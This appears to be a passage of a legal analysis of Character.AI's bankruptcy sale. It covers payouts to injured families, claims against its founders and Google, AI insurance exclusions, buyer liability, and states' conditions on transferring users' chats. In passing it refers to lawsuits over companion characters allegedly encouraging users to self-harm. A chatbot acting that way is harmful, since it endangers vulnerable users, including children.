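In the last row, a family with a $5 million claim would receive between $1.1 million and $2.2 million. The family could receive less, because at its earlier rate of loss the company would lose more than $20 million between filing and the end of December, although the departure of staff to Disney should reduce its costs. The company may also have had some cash of its own, which would increase the payment.

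The liabilities are even harder to estimate. The $50 million to $100 million range is one of the standard ranges on a bankruptcy form, and a company has no reliable way to value lawsuits that have not gone to trial. A single new $50 million judgment would double the lower estimate and halve what everyone else receives. The non-cash part of the winning bid may not help injured people. If Smirks and Pangs takes over a debt to a supplier, for example, the supplier gets paid but the families still depend on the cash.

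Civil penalties and punitive damages may go unpaid in bankruptcy. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, they rank behind other creditors' claims unless they compensate for an actual loss. Chapter 11 does not impose that order automatically, but a plan for paying creditors can adopt it. Adopting it would be fairer to families, since punishing an insolvent company mostly takes money from its other creditors.

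### Founders, Google and insurers

The automatic stay normally protects only the bankrupt company, so a family that has not settled can keep suing the founders and Google. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan cannot cancel claims against people outside the bankruptcy without the claimants' consent. Google could easily pay any likely award, but a claimant would first have to prove its alleged role as a supplier. Two families sued both founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a Texas federal court in December 2024, and the states attached the families' complaint to their filing in the bankruptcy, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026).

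Creditors may also ask what happened to the $2.7 billion from Google's 2024 licence deal. If the company passed money on to shareholders when it could not cover its debts, the bankruptcy estate might be able to recover it. Federal bankruptcy law reaches back two years, which just misses a deal announced on 2 August 2024, but Delaware law generally allows four. Creditors should check which of the company's claims Disney is buying, because once a claim is sold, it can no longer bring in money for them.

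Insurance is the other possible source of compensation. Some insurers now exclude injuries caused by AI, but many policies do not. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to their policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury as well as for harms such as defamation.

For insurance coverage, the date of the injury can matter more than the date of the lawsuit. A policy that covers injuries occurring in 2023 or 2024 may still pay for one from those years, even if the company's 2026 policy excludes AI. Other policies cover only claims made while they are in force, and under some policies the company's legal fees reduce the limited sum available to pay a family. A claimant's lawyer should ask for every policy since the product's launch.

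A stronger accusation can also make it harder to collect from the defendant's insurer. California bars insurers from covering a company's wilful wrongdoing or paying its punitive damages. When Adam Raine's parents accused OpenAI of intentional misconduct, they gave any insurer of the company a reason to refuse to pay. The risk is small with a defendant as large as OpenAI, but it could determine whether a family suing a small companion app receives anything.

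### When a buyer inherits liability

Outside bankruptcy, a company that buys another's assets usually does not take on its liabilities. The main exceptions are when the buyer agrees to take them on, when the sale is really a merger, when the buyer is the old company under a new name, or when the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors. California courts can also hold a buyer responsible for the seller's defective products if the buyer continues the same product line and the sale leaves injured people with no adequate remedy against the seller.

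A bankruptcy sale can remove most of these risks. Character.AI's maker wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so that creditors must seek payment from the sale proceeds instead of the buyer. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware has interpreted the power to sell assets this way broadly. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed at the earlier $10 million price goes further by requiring a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes, Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

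Courts have refused to apply such an order to people who never had proper notice of the sale, which could matter to a child whose parents have not yet discovered the chats. The order also does not excuse what the buyer does later. If a character encourages a user to self-harm both before and after the sale, the new owner might escape liability for the first conversation but would be responsible for running the product that produced the second. It would also struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, given the lawsuits it knew about when it bought the app.

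### The states' conditions for users' data

On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what they would expect of any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes nine conditions:

1. Age checks that do not rely only on a date of birth the user supplies
2. Limits on open-ended chat for minors
3. Removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
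4. Safeguards for users in crisis
5. A privacy programme
6. Advertising opt-outs that work across a user's devices
7. No training on chats beyond what users and parents agreed to
8. A chance for every user to delete their data before a sale
9. No misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human

The company had already barred users it identified as minors from open-ended chat, but the states pointed out that a buyer could reverse this voluntary change. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a standard contract the company filed for bidders on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions. The version that Smirks and Pangs signed later that month added promises by the seller about privacy and age checks, but those promises expire when the sale closes.

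Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). The ruling would concern how to run the auction, not whether a buyer must meet the nine conditions. On 23 November, a larger group of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. They warned that the buyer could resell the data and ignore requests to delete it (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*).

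The states had also joined the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, in calling for a privacy ombudsman (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*). Bankruptcy law provides for one when a company wants to sell personal data that its privacy policy said it would not transfer. Bot Mutiny argues that Character.AI's policy contains no such promise. The attorneys general point to its statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company answers that it is selling a working app, not handing data to a data buyer, and that users can keep their accounts only if their chats move with the app. That is a reasonable answer for people who want to keep talking to their characters, especially since losing a companion can be distressing, but it does not explain why those who would rather leave should not be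 able to delete their chats before the sale.

After the auction, the company announced that it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or associated data to Smirks and Pangs. This meets one of the states' main demands, but only for minors the company can identify. About 2.1 million of its 21.6 million American accounts had a declared age under 18 by March 2025, and the states say many other children's accounts are probably classed as adult. The company could reduce that error by estimating the ages of the remaining users before the transfer. It should also keep the excluded chats secure until courts and families no longer need them as evidence. The sale also includes the AI models, so removing a child's account would not undo any training on that child's conversations.
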